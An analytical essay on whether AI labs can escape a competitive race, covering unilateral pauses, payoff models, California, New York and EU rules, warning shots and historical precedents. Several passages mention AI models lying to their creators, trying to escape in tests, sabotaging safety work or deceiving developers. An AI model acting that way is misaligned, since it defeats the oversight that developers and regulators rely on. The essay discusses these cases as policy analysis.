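The 40 percent figure for a full-year pause is an assumption. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about that level, and Gan chose the learning rate to match. The figures for shorter pauses depend on the same learning rate, so the table can't confirm that a pause would teach labs this much.

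Waiting is much more dangerous later in the period. Racing labs get halfway up the capability scale in about month 15. If they all stop for six months at that point, the danger ahead still falls by 40 percent, but the danger from existing models during the stop cancels about three fifths of that gain. The formulas imply that after roughly month 16, a stop of any length adds more danger than it removes.

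A lab is more likely to find alarming behaviour in a powerful system than in a weak one. If it stops training the next model but keeps using the one that alarmed it, it may be pausing the wrong thing. Withdrawing the existing model, or restricting what it can reach, would remove some of the danger of waiting. The exact timing of a pause depends on how much of the danger comes from models already in use.

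### When a delay is worth having

A pause can be valuable even if the race then resumes with the same incentives. In the simplest case, the lab finds a fix. Safety knowledge grows steadily in Gan's model, but a particular flaw may take two weeks or two years to repair, or may have no known remedy. If the repair takes less time than the lab's lead over its rivals, the lab can make it and still be first. The race then continues at the same speed, but with one fewer dangerous system.

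The gain is much larger if rivals copy the fix. In Gan's model, a lab that pauses capability research has something to teach them only if it moves its idle computing power into safety research. If it moves all of the 50 percent of its computing power that went into capability, it learns about safety roughly 2.2 times as fast. A lab that merely stops capability research learns about safety no faster than rivals who spend the same on it, and is better prepared only because its capability has stopped rising.

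This case can be calculated from Gan's formulas, though Gan doesn't do so. If one lab does this for six months at the start of the period and keeps the results to itself, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 66 percent. If both rivals then adopt everything extra it learned, the chance falls to about 49 percent, which is lower than if all three labs had stopped for six months and continued their ordinary safety research. The 49 percent figure is a best case because it assumes that the findings apply to the rivals' systems, that the rivals hadn't already made the same discoveries, and that they don't respond to greater safety by racing faster. Gan finds that faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit when safety research becomes more productive.

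Rivals are more likely to copy a fix that is cheap and doesn't slow them down. A better monitoring method, for example, might spread within weeks. But acting on a finding that models above a certain size are unsafe to train would mean giving up the race, and publishing the finding doesn't make that more attractive.

Finally, a pause may gain time to agree on a common rule. In the table above, a six-month stop by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while a common rule with no limit on delay lowers it by 69. Raising the chance of getting such a rule by just over 7 percentage points would therefore reduce the risk as much as the stop does. For the milder rule, which delays development by at most 12 months, the required increase is 18 points.

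Gan's model leaves out the political question of whether a pause makes a rule more likely. A pause might show officials that the lab means what it says about the danger, or it might equally persuade them that companies can handle such dangers themselves. A rule might also come too late, because governments seldom legislate within a few weeks, which may be all the lead a lab has.

### Leaving the lead to a less careful lab

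Opponents of unilateral pauses often argue that careful labs will stop while reckless ones continue. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, attributes a version of this argument to the writer Scott Alexander, who says that criticism of AI progress mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first". Anthropic's reason for revising its policy is much the same. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also argued that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground, and it wants all labs to adopt the same thresholds.

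A pause by one lab can make its own system safer and still raise the overall risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that only the first lab to finish can cause one, and that a careful lab has a 40 percent chance of finishing first. Its system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a rival's. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 percent. If a long pause lowers the risk from the careful lab's system to 6 percent but also lowers its chance of finishing first to 30 percent, the overall risk rises slightly, to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 30 = 22.8 percent.

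Small changes reverse this result. If the rivals learn enough from the pause to cut their risk from 30 to 28 percent, the overall risk falls to 21.4 percent. If the lab finds the same improvement in a pause short enough that it is still 40 percent likely to be first, the overall risk falls to 20.4 percent.

The objection also rests on the assumption that the lab considering a pause is the careful one. A lab that has just caught its own system doing something dangerous may have better intentions than its rivals, but it may well have the worse system at that moment. Suppose the lab has a 40 percent chance of being first, its system carries a 50 percent risk, and its rivals' systems carry a 30 percent risk. Without a pause, the overall risk is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 percent. If a pause cuts the lab's risk to 10 percent but lowers its chance of being first to 30 percent, the overall risk is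 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 percent. The argument for keeping the lead is therefore weakest just after a detection, unless the rivals' systems share the flaw.

The three labs also can't all be the most careful. If each thinks it is, none of them pauses, and each can give the others' recklessness as its reason. An outside assessment of whose safeguards are better would help. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with competitors when it relies on this argument, but Anthropic makes that comparison itself, from what it can find out about them.

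Grace replies more broadly that people treat strong economic pressure as irresistible and temporary delays as worthless. She lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, including human cloning and genetic modification of people, which countries have barely pursued even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. These examples are evidence against the idea that any useful technology will inevitably arrive as fast as possible. They are less relevant to a lab pausing alone, because most of them involved laws, regulators or a stigma that constrained everyone in the field.

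## The argument that governments and outsiders would respond

Labs aren't the only ones who decide whether a race continues. A regulator can forbid a release, a court can award damages, and customers can leave. People who expect a discovery to change the race usually rely on such outsiders, and their argument has six premises:

1. Evidence of the danger becomes known outside the lab.
2. Outsiders believe it.
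3. Some of them have power over labs.
4. They use that power on every competitor, and not only on the lab that reported the danger.
5. They act before the next system makes action useless.
6. The response reaches foreign rivals or leads them to follow.

If each of the six premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 53 percent. So someone can think each step is likely and still expect the race to resume.

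There may be several detections, though. If four detections each had an independent 26 percent chance of success, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But the chances probably aren't independent. If one alarm achieves nothing because no regulator can stop a training run, the next will fail for the same reason unless the law changes in between.

### Does the evidence get out?

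Evidence gets out most easily when a system harms someone outside the lab. Hugging Face, for example, didn't need OpenAI's permission to describe the July 2026 break-in. If a lab finds a danger in its own tests, outsiders depend on the lab, an employee or an independent evaluator to tell them.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers to the government. According to the law's text in AGORA, developers may not punish employees for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

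Even reported evidence may stay within the government office that receives it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of them each year. It may pass individual reports to the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to.

In Ding's model, a confidential channel lets an advanced lab report a danger without revealing its progress to rivals. But customers and investors can't react to a report they never see, so confidentiality leaves the response almost entirely to officials.

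The largest gap is models that a lab uses only internally. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that these are often a lab's most capable systems and are among the least regulated. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If the leading lab is only weeks ahead, its rivals could catch up between quarterly summaries.

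### Do outsiders believe it?

Independent testing gives outsiders a better reason to believe a warning than the lab's word. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), commits signatories to giving outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The commitment has an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and it doesn't cover models that the company has never put on the market.

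Belief in the danger may also fade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity should not build superintelligence. On the book's website, in *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that people in about 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the reaction was a "collective shrug". Each case was easy to dismiss as rare or contrived, and was only slightly worse than the last.

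They wrote this in August 2025, when most of the evidence came from laboratory tests. A break-in at another company is harder to dismiss as contrived than a laboratory test, though people can still blame it on one lab's poor security.

### How outsiders change a lab's payoffs

In the two-lab example, racing adds 31 to a lab's expected payoff whatever its rival does. An outsider can therefore end the race with a penalty of more than 31 for racing or a reward of more than 31 for restraint.

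| Outsider | What it can do to a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Fine it, inspect it or forbid a release | Have only the powers that the law gives them |
| Legislators | Create new duties and powers, or threaten to | Usually slow |
| Courts | Award damages, or order a company to stop | Need someone to sue, usually after harm |
| Insurers | Charge for risk in advance, or refuse cover | Can't pay for a global catastrophe |
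| Customers | Take their business away | May move to a rival that is racing just as hard |
| Investors | Withhold money or charge more for it | May reward speed |
| Employees | Disclose evidence, refuse work or leave | The lab may replace them |
| Foreign governments | Close their markets, restrict supplies or agree to matching limits | May speed up their own labs instead |

Lawsuits have limited power to deter labs from racing. In the example, each lab that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it had to pay for any catastrophe it caused, the damages would need to exceed 310, more than three times the whole prize, before their expected cost outweighed the gain of 31. A catastrophe would also leave the lab unable to pay. Courts have more influence over harms that a company can survive and pay for.

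Compulsory insurance would make the lab pay before any harm occurred. Insuring against a 10 percent risk of 310 in damages would cost at least 31, plus the insurer's costs, enough to make racing unprofitable. But the insurer would need to be able to pay the claim. Tan's proposal that labs deposit money in advance has a similar limit.

Customers could make racing alone less attractive by changing who gets the prize. If their objections cut a lone racer's prize from 90 to 55, it could expect 49.5, slightly less than the 50 it would get from a joint pause. But after an incident, customers are more likely to want the same product from another company than to punish racing in general.

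The same is true of investors who move their money from one lab to another. If investors lost confidence in the whole industry, every lab would have less to spend on computing, but a single incident may not cause that. Employees who resign in protest mainly slow their own lab. The workers who signed the July petition recognised this when they asked for a coordinated slowdown.

Governments are the outsiders best placed to impose a common rule. How quickly they could do so would depend partly on the powers they already had.

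### Legal powers before July 2026

| | In force at the start of July 2026? | Deadline for incident reports | Can it halt training or release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Neither | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same kind of imminent risk | Neither, on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
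| EU AI Act | Duties yes, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Release in the EU, but no express power over training | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Both, but the company decides | None of its own |

SB 53 mostly gives the state information. Only the attorney general can seek its fines, and they are tiny compared with what labs compete for. If the prize of 100 in the example were $100 billion, a lab would gain $31 billion by racing, which is 31,000 times the maximum fine of $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would have made little difference.

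One provision could have more effect than the fine suggests. It requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so a voluntary promise in it to stop becomes a legal duty. But the developer can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's change to its own policy shows how much a revision can remove.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with fewer operations would be outside the law.

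New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop or operate an advanced model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but does not cover whether its models are safe. A company that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day.

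The EU has the strongest powers, but it couldn't use them before August. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced models, can first demand documents and then evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can then ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be more than €9 billion.

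A recall would remove a model from the European market, but the lab could keep using it internally elsewhere. The Act also excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some duties do apply while a company is developing a model for sale, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run.

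The code of practice goes further on paper. Its signatories will continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria, but they must be measurable for the main risks and include a safety margin. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

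The United States had no equivalent federal system. Mehta notes that neither of the two agencies best suited to receive incident reports could require labs to send them. The White House was trying to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

None of the new AI laws gave a regulator a ready-made way to stop a lab. Officials could try to use other laws that applied to labs, including ordinary liability law and the emergency powers that the President uses in *AI 2027*, but they would have to work out during a crisis whether these covered a dangerous AI system.

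### Would the response bind every lab?

A response that targets only the lab with the alarming system can simply hand the race to its rival. Suppose a government makes racing cost 35:

| Who faces the cost | Lab A | Lab B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | Races | Races | 40, 40 |
| Lab A only | Pauses | Races | 9, 81 |
| Both labs | Pauses | Pauses | 50, 50 |

If only Lab A faces the cost, its discovery reduces its own payoff from 40 to 9 and more than doubles Lab B's. A lab that expected this would have a strong reason to test less, or to describe its findings as harmless. If both labs face the cost, each does better than before.

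Legislation has an advantage here because it normally applies to every company above some threshold, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. Enforcement tends to be narrower, since investigators start with the company that had the incident. Under Article 93, for example, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding on that company alone.

The EU code is also incomplete because it's voluntary. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. Meta still has to follow the AI Act itself. Christoph expects companies outside the code to get more requests for information, which gives them some reason to join.

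### Would it come in time?

California passed SB 53 almost nine months after it was introduced in January 2025. New York's final amendment takes effect about nine months after the governor signed it. A law that took nine months to pass and another nine to take effect would need 18 months, as long as the whole critical period when labs race in Gan's model. The EU's enforcement powers over advanced models began two years after the AI Act entered into force.

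Regulators can act faster once they have powers, but they may still be too slow. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission teams that enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Those teams opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of their early cases led to a fine in the first year. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough.

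Too few staff could slow the response further. In July 2026, 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked on AI safety, according to Joana Soares. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 safety staff in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

If executives expect a law, they may slow down before it takes effect. A government can create that expectation with little effort, but only while the threat of a law is credible. If labs expect the decisive system to be built before the law takes effect, the threat could even give them a reason to finish building it before then.

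### Would foreign rivals follow?

A government can influence foreign labs by controlling access to something they want. Most of the leading labs are based outside the EU, but the EU can fine them and keep their models out of a large market. A lab might apply European standards everywhere because maintaining two versions of a model is expensive. Or it could release a weaker model in Europe and keep the strongest for use elsewhere.

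This gives the EU some influence over American labs, but much less over a Chinese lab that earns little in Europe. Using that influence may also provoke a political backlash. Joana Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

If American rules don't apply in China, the American labs as a group are in the position of Lab A in the second row of the table above. Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month gap suggests they could slow down for a while without losing the lead. A domestic rule might therefore allow enough time for talks, but not enough to make an agreement unnecessary.

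Foreign governments could also follow without pressure, because a catastrophe would harm them too. Whether they do depends on what they can verify. Regulators in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea already cooperate on methods for testing AI. Christoph's list of participants doesn't include China, whose cooperation would matter most for the race between governments.

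### What makes a warning shot effective

A large shock might make several of the six premises true at once, by making a danger public and hard to deny. Whether a particular event would do so depends on at least eight conditions:

- **Likely:** it has a reasonable chance of happening.
- **Timely:** it happens while people can still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** people feel its effects or can easily picture them.
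- **Sudden:** it happens too quickly for people to get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it goes beyond what people already thought possible.
- **Attributable:** people see AI as a cause.
- **Restraining:** it turns people against the race instead of convincing them that they need more AI.
- **Answerable:** someone with influence has a workable response ready.

The first seven depend largely on the event. Here is how three possible warning shots might do:

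| | AI helps someone start a pandemic | AI helps someone cut off power or water | A lab catches its model sabotaging safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Perhaps too late | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain, after many smaller attacks | Depends on how it becomes public |
| Unexpected | Yes | Uncertain | Less so after each published case |
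| Attributable | Difficult to prove | Often possible | Yes |
| Restraining | Uncertain | Uncertain | Perhaps |

These ratings are judgements, and nobody knows how many conditions an event has to meet. But the comparison shows why the most frightening event might not be the most useful warning. Investigators could spend years arguing about where a pandemic came from, while people would want AI's help in developing vaccines. After a cyberattack, companies would offer AI systems that find and repair weak points. These uses of AI might be sensible, but they wouldn't slow the race.

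Sabotage by a lab's own model is much more direct evidence of the danger of losing control. But nobody outside the lab has been harmed, and the public may see it as a software fault that engineers found and fixed.

### Why prepare proposals beforehand

A crisis gives officials little time to design a policy, so they tend to use one that already exists. Preparing a policy in advance also makes agreement easier, because neither lab in the example knows yet whose system will cause the alarm. If the response will bind only that lab, each has an even chance of getting 9 or 81, an average of 45. A rule that binds both gives each 50, so both should prefer it. Once Lab A has found the danger in its own system, Lab B can expect 81 if the response binds only Lab A, so it has a strong reason to oppose a common rule.

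Mehta proposes a system of this kind, modelled on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Labs and outside researchers would report dangers to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to expert groups with plans ready, such as cutting an AI system off from the network. Mehta wants this because finding a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

Each internal system would also get a score for how much damage it could do if misaligned:

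Score = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the system's autonomy and R is its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5, the score is 40. If the lab gave the system the widest reach in the industry, R would be 1 and the score would double to 80. A higher score would bring stricter controls, such as more isolation and independent testing. Faster progress across the industry would also tighten the controls on all the most important labs, so the scheme is closer to a common rule than to an investigation of one company.

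The score is a flawed measure of danger across the industry because Mehta defines autonomy, A, relative to the most autonomous system any lab has built. If every lab's systems became twice as autonomous, A would stay the same for all of them. Mehta's other triggers, including dangerous-capability tests, could catch some of this increase. The scheme is also only a proposal, and it would begin as a voluntary trial.

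One risk of preparation is that people who have waited years to pass a law may exaggerate the first incident that seems to justify it. If the incident turns out to be minor, officials may trust them less when a serious one occurs.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about shocks

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world respond sensibly. Their main example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet in August 2025 such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. The subject had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder.

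The example is strong evidence that a disaster doesn't automatically lead governments to deal with its possible causes. It's weaker evidence that they can't act, because many closed businesses and borders within weeks. They responded forcefully to the immediate harm, but much less to a cause they couldn't prove. They might respond the same way to an AI disaster whose cause is disputed.

Their other example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in many governments were ready to propose one. So they doubt that warning shots will be enough, and they also want people to prepare for them.

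They also raise an objection that preparation wouldn't remove. A superintelligence capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. Labs could then blame the incident on that system's weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a weapon, for example, labs might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

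A government that wanted to respond might not know what to fix, but it doesn't need to understand the fault to stop a lab from building a stronger system. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can examine an AI model's failure in such detail, so labs train the bad behaviour away without learning exactly what caused it. This is a good reason to doubt quick repairs, and the lack of an explanation is also a reason to stop labs from building stronger systems.

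### Could an alerted government race harder?

A government warned that AI is dangerous also learns that AI is powerful. In the RAND model, greater danger favours restraint, but a bigger prize for coming first favours acceleration.

With the values used earlier, a country that accelerates alone gains 27 minus the added danger. If that danger is 20, accelerating is worth 7. A warning that doubled the danger to 40 would make restraint stable. But if the warning also doubled the advantage of first place over second, accelerating would be worth 54 − 40 = 14, and the government would have twice as much reason to race as it did before the warning.

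Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the danger of superintelligence seriously in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* and concluded that the United States had to stay well ahead of China. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview also combined a warning with a call to keep the lead.

More awareness of superintelligence may at first make a government less likely to slow AI down. A government that gives it little thought might still slow AI down because voters worry about jobs, fraud or their children. If it comes to see AI as a decisive weapon, national security may override those worries. It has a strong reason to stop only if it also concludes that its own labs couldn't control the weapon. Katzke and Futerman's argument for cooperation between states relies on governments reaching that second conclusion, and a government could go years without reaching it.

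How governments respond probably depends on the kind of danger found. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking gives officials a reason to get such models before their country's enemies do. A model that deceives its own developers gives officials less reason to want one sooner, because it threatens whoever builds it. Evidence of dangerous behavior should therefore be more likely than evidence of dangerous capability to lead to restraint, unless officials conclude that only a foreign or careless lab would have lost control.

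## What earlier near-disasters changed

Discoveries and narrow escapes in other competitions have given governments a reason to step in. Four well-documented cases help test the premises about outsiders.

| | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Laboratory accidents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came to light | Germany had no atomic bomb and was far from building one | Two governments had come close to nuclear war | A sedative caused severe birth defects | Leading US laboratories had mishandled dangerous germs |
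| Who was competing | The US and its allies against Germany | The US and the Soviet Union | Drug makers | Research groups, for grants and publications |
| Authority over all competitors | None | None | Yes, over everyone selling in the US | Only over research with US federal money |
| Changes within two years | The US built and used the bomb; talks on international control stalled | A hotline and a partial test ban | A law requiring proof that drugs are safe and effective | A pause in federal funding for some experiments |
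| Did the competition go on? | Yes, with the Soviet Union as the new rival | Yes, with more warheads | Yes, under new rules | Yes, and later under a review that few projects went through |

Of the four cases, only thalidomide ended with a rule that bound every competitor. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). They are also far from random, because people remember near-disasters that were dramatic or led to something. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public learned of this only in the 1990s, so for years it couldn't affect anyone outside the Soviet military. The four cases can show how a response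 comes about or fails to, but nobody knows how many similar cases have stayed secret.

### The Manhattan Project without its rival

The United States started building an atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would get one first. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Americans didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got.

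In November 1944, documents from Strasbourg convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of the Alsos Mission, that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as later calling this evidence "irrefutable". The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, says certainty came in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had got further into Germany. Either way, the United States had spent about two years racing a rival that had largely dropped out, and it learned this months before its first bomb test in July 1945.

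The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned and returned to England. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had already doubted his work was justified but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear.

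His resignation put no pressure on anyone who might have stopped the work, because hardly anyone heard the reason for it. Security officials suspected him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). The public and most of Congress didn't know the project existed.

By then the project also had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and it dropped two atomic bombs there in August 1945. Rotblat later recalled hearing Groves remark in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. In 1946, the American government proposed international control of atomic energy, but it couldn't agree on terms with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

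The Alsos Mission's finding was good news rather than a near-disaster, but it bears on the common claim that a lab races only because its rivals do. The United States kept going after its rival had dropped out, as a player would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a trust dilemma. It was fighting a world war, so a company might behave differently, but the case is a reason to be suspicious when a lab says it would gladly slow down if it had no rivals.

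### The missile crisis and the arms race

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and both countries prepared for war. After almost two weeks, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey.

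The Cuban missile crisis badly frightened the American and Soviet governments, and within a year they made two agreements. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington, since messages during the crisis had sometimes taken hours to arrive. In August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

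Neither agreement limited the number of weapons:

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1964 | 29,500 | 5,200 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |

In the two years after the Cuban missile crisis, the American nuclear stockpile grew by about 15 percent and the Soviet one by more than half. American growth slowed, from about 6,900 extra warheads in the two years before the crisis to 3,900 in the two years after. But the United States had been building at an exceptional rate since the late 1950s, so the slowdown may have had little to do with the crisis. Soviet growth didn't slow. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, ten years after the crisis. The American figures are rounded from declassified government totals, and the Soviet ones are outside researchers' estimates.

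The test ban was still a real change. The three countries that signed it stopped testing in the atmosphere for good and tested underground instead, which ended most of the radioactive fallout from their programmes. The treaty affected how carefully they raced more than how fast.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also covered only tests that each side could detect for itself. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake might have required inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. France and China didn't sign, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

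It is hard to say how much the crisis contributed to the test ban. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the public was worried about fallout even before then. The crisis probably helped to finish an agreement that was already partly written, but no similar agreement on warheads was ready.

### Thalidomide and the drug makers

In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), got an application to sell a sedative called Kevadon, better known as thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, and doctors widely prescribed it for morning sickness. Clarke recounts in *50 Years* that Kelsey thought the company's safety data were incomplete and refused to approve the drug, despite its increasing pressure on her.

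In 1961, reports began to connect thalidomide with severe birth defects. The drug caused more than 10,000 cases worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States escaped most of the harm, but about 20,000 American patients had taken the drug in an unregulated trial, since companies could send doctors new drugs to try on patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for about two years, with little success. The Washington Post reported on Kelsey's refusal in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment. The vote was unanimous, according to the FDA.

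Before the amendment, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing an application unless the FDA objected. Afterwards, it had to wait for the FDA's approval and provide well-controlled clinical studies showing that the drug was safe and effective. It also had to report harmful side effects promptly. These requirements applied to every company selling new drugs in the United States, including those that had nothing to do with thalidomide.

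Drug makers kept competing to be first, but they could no longer get ahead by skipping the tests. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a changed race. The new approach to trials also had drawbacks. *Orphans in the Market* describes it as rigorous but expensive, and the idea of "orphan" drugs, which companies neglect because too few people would buy them, emerged in the same period.

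Kefauver's original bill was also meant to lower drug prices, but Congress removed most of its measures for increasing price competition. Thalidomide had made drug safety urgent but gave nobody a new reason to care about prices. A lab's opponents might similarly find that an AI incident helps only the proposals that seem relevant to it.

Other governments also acted. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of a different drug, notes that Britain responded to thalidomide by creating its Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a system for reporting side effects. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* adds that several countries passed laws similar to the American one. No treaty required this, but the victims lived in many countries, and companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to do the studies anyway.

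Thalidomide was a near miss only in the United States. Elsewhere it was a disaster, and newspapers could print photographs of the children it had harmed. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether Congress would have acted on Kelsey's doubts alone. Her power to refuse the drug also came from an earlier disaster. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded by requiring companies to submit safety data before selling new drugs. That requirement gave the FDA part of the authority it needed to keep thalidomide off the American market.

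### Gain-of-function research after 2014

The fourth case began in 2011, when two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread easily between humans. The ferret experiments were gain-of-function research, a term biologists also use for many harmless changes.

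The researchers first tried a voluntary pause. In January 2012, 39 of them agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause, then ended it after about a year, and the work resumed. During the pause, US health officials drafted a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

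Then, in 2014, leading government laboratories disclosed that workers had shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. But if the best laboratories in the country could make such mistakes, they could presumably make them with an enhanced virus too.

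In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It allowed exceptions for urgent public health or security needs. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy. That policy came more than three years later, after two international symposia, a commissioned risk analysis and a report from an advisory board.

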